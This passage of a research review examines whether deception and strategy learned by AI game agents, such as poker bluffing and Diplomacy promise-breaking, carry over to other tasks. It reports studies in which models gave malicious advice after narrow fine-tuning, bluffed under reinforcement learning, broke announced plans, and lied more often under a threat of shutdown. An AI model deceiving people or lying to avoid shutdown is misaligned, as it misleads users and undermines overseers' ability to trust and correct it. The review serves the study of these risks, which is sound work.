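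SPIRAL's results on unfamiliar games are ambiguous for a similar reason. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97%, but so did an instruction-tuned model. In noughts and crosses, the untrained model did worse than a player who moved at random. The model probably often failed to give a legal move, so much of the improvement may come from answering properly.

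More specific skills also seem to have carried over. When models each trained on a single game played each other at Pig Dice, the poker model won 91.7% of the time and the negotiation model 1.1%. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for habits of reasoning in the models' written work. By late in training, the models reasoned case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

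The benchmarks in these studies mostly pose a question and score the answer. They do not measure whether a model accepts a loss now for a gain later, so even a large and genuine improvement would be weak evidence that patience learned in games carries over to other tasks. The benchmark closest to long practical work was SWE-bench, which tests repairing real software, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no conclusive change on it. A better test would be to train models on games that reward investment, such as Generals.io with its castles, then give them an unrelated task where an early loss leads to a larger gain later. Copies trained on games without such investments would be the control.

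### Whether practice at bluffing changes honesty elsewhere

Liu and colleagues trained models on Kuhn poker, where good players bluff, but tested the models' reasoning and not their honesty. The evidence on whether practice at bluffing carries over to other tasks is therefore indirect.

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice and other harmful answers on about 20% of unrelated tasks, up from none. This result may not extend to training on poker, because poker players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing, whereas insecure code harms the person who asked for help.

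A post by the AI company Anthropic discusses inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly ask for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that this can keep a model from learning to misbehave more widely. The rules of poker might have a similar effect because they permit bluffing, so a model that learns to bluff at poker might not become deceptive in other tasks, but this is a guess.

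The rewards in the new task probably matter as well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems where a model can either make an honest attempt or bluff. In one run, bluffs returned after a cut in the reward for honest attempts, though honest attempts still received more reward on average. The share of bluffs peaked at about 8% and then fell to about 2%. In a run whose earlier phase had assigned rewards by lottery instead of checking answers, bluffs rose to 57%.

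Models also mislead others in games without being specially trained to. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game announced for the next turn with what they then did. Their actions differed from their announcements 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65% when they had it. Some of these mismatches may be changes of plan, as with the broken promises in Diplomacy. Even so, they are common enough without game training that a study of such training has to measure honesty both before and after it.

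Researchers could isolate the effect of bluffing by training one copy of a model on ordinary Kuhn poker and another on a version with the cards face up, which makes bluffing impossible. They could then compare how honestly the two copies report their own failures in another task, such as coding. If learning to bluff makes a model more deceptive in other tasks, further training may be able to reduce that deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that asking models to be truthful didn't reliably reduce deception in dialogue, but that training them with a reward targeting deception worked better.

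### From ability to motive

The game systems provide the least support for the third claim, because only the score was at stake and nothing in their training required a goal that extended beyond the episode.

A language model can respond to stakes set by its instructions rather than by the game. *Lying to Win* (2026) reports that a model never lied when its instructions only defined what counted as losing. Under a threat of shutdown, it lied in 17% to 83% of games, depending on the category of object in the game. Some categories had only six games, and a model may treat such a threat as part of a story. But the game was otherwise the same, so the difference came from the threat, and a model's record in a game may be a poor guide to what it does when something else is at stake.

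### Precedent or special case

It is reasonable to cite game agents as precedents for strategic deception. Nobody programmed Pluribus or DeepNash to bluff, and both learned to do it because it helped them win. Peter Park and colleagues include Cicero's broken promises in their survey of AI deception for much the same reason. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both brilliant discoveries and unwanted exploits, in games and well beyond them. On this view, developers should expect deception wherever it raises the score.

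Others argue that bluffing by game programs depends on the closed setting. A poker program that can only bet, call or fold can deceive opponents only about its cards, and it learned when to do so from a vast number of exactly scored hands. The Utrecht project's objection to Omohundro's chess robot rests on a similar idea. On this view, an agent that misleads people in open-ended work would need abilities and incentives that the game systems never had.

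The two sides disagree more about how closely other work will come to resemble games than about the games themselves. Programs can already check answers in mathematics and run tests on code, and *GlyphBench* packages hundreds of tasks with repeatable episodes and bounded scores. Each such environment restores some of the conditions in the table, but an agent with access to a computer still has far more possible actions than any board game allows. Games are a fairly close precedent for such environments when deception raises the score, but a much more distant one for a task that takes years and that nobody can repeat.
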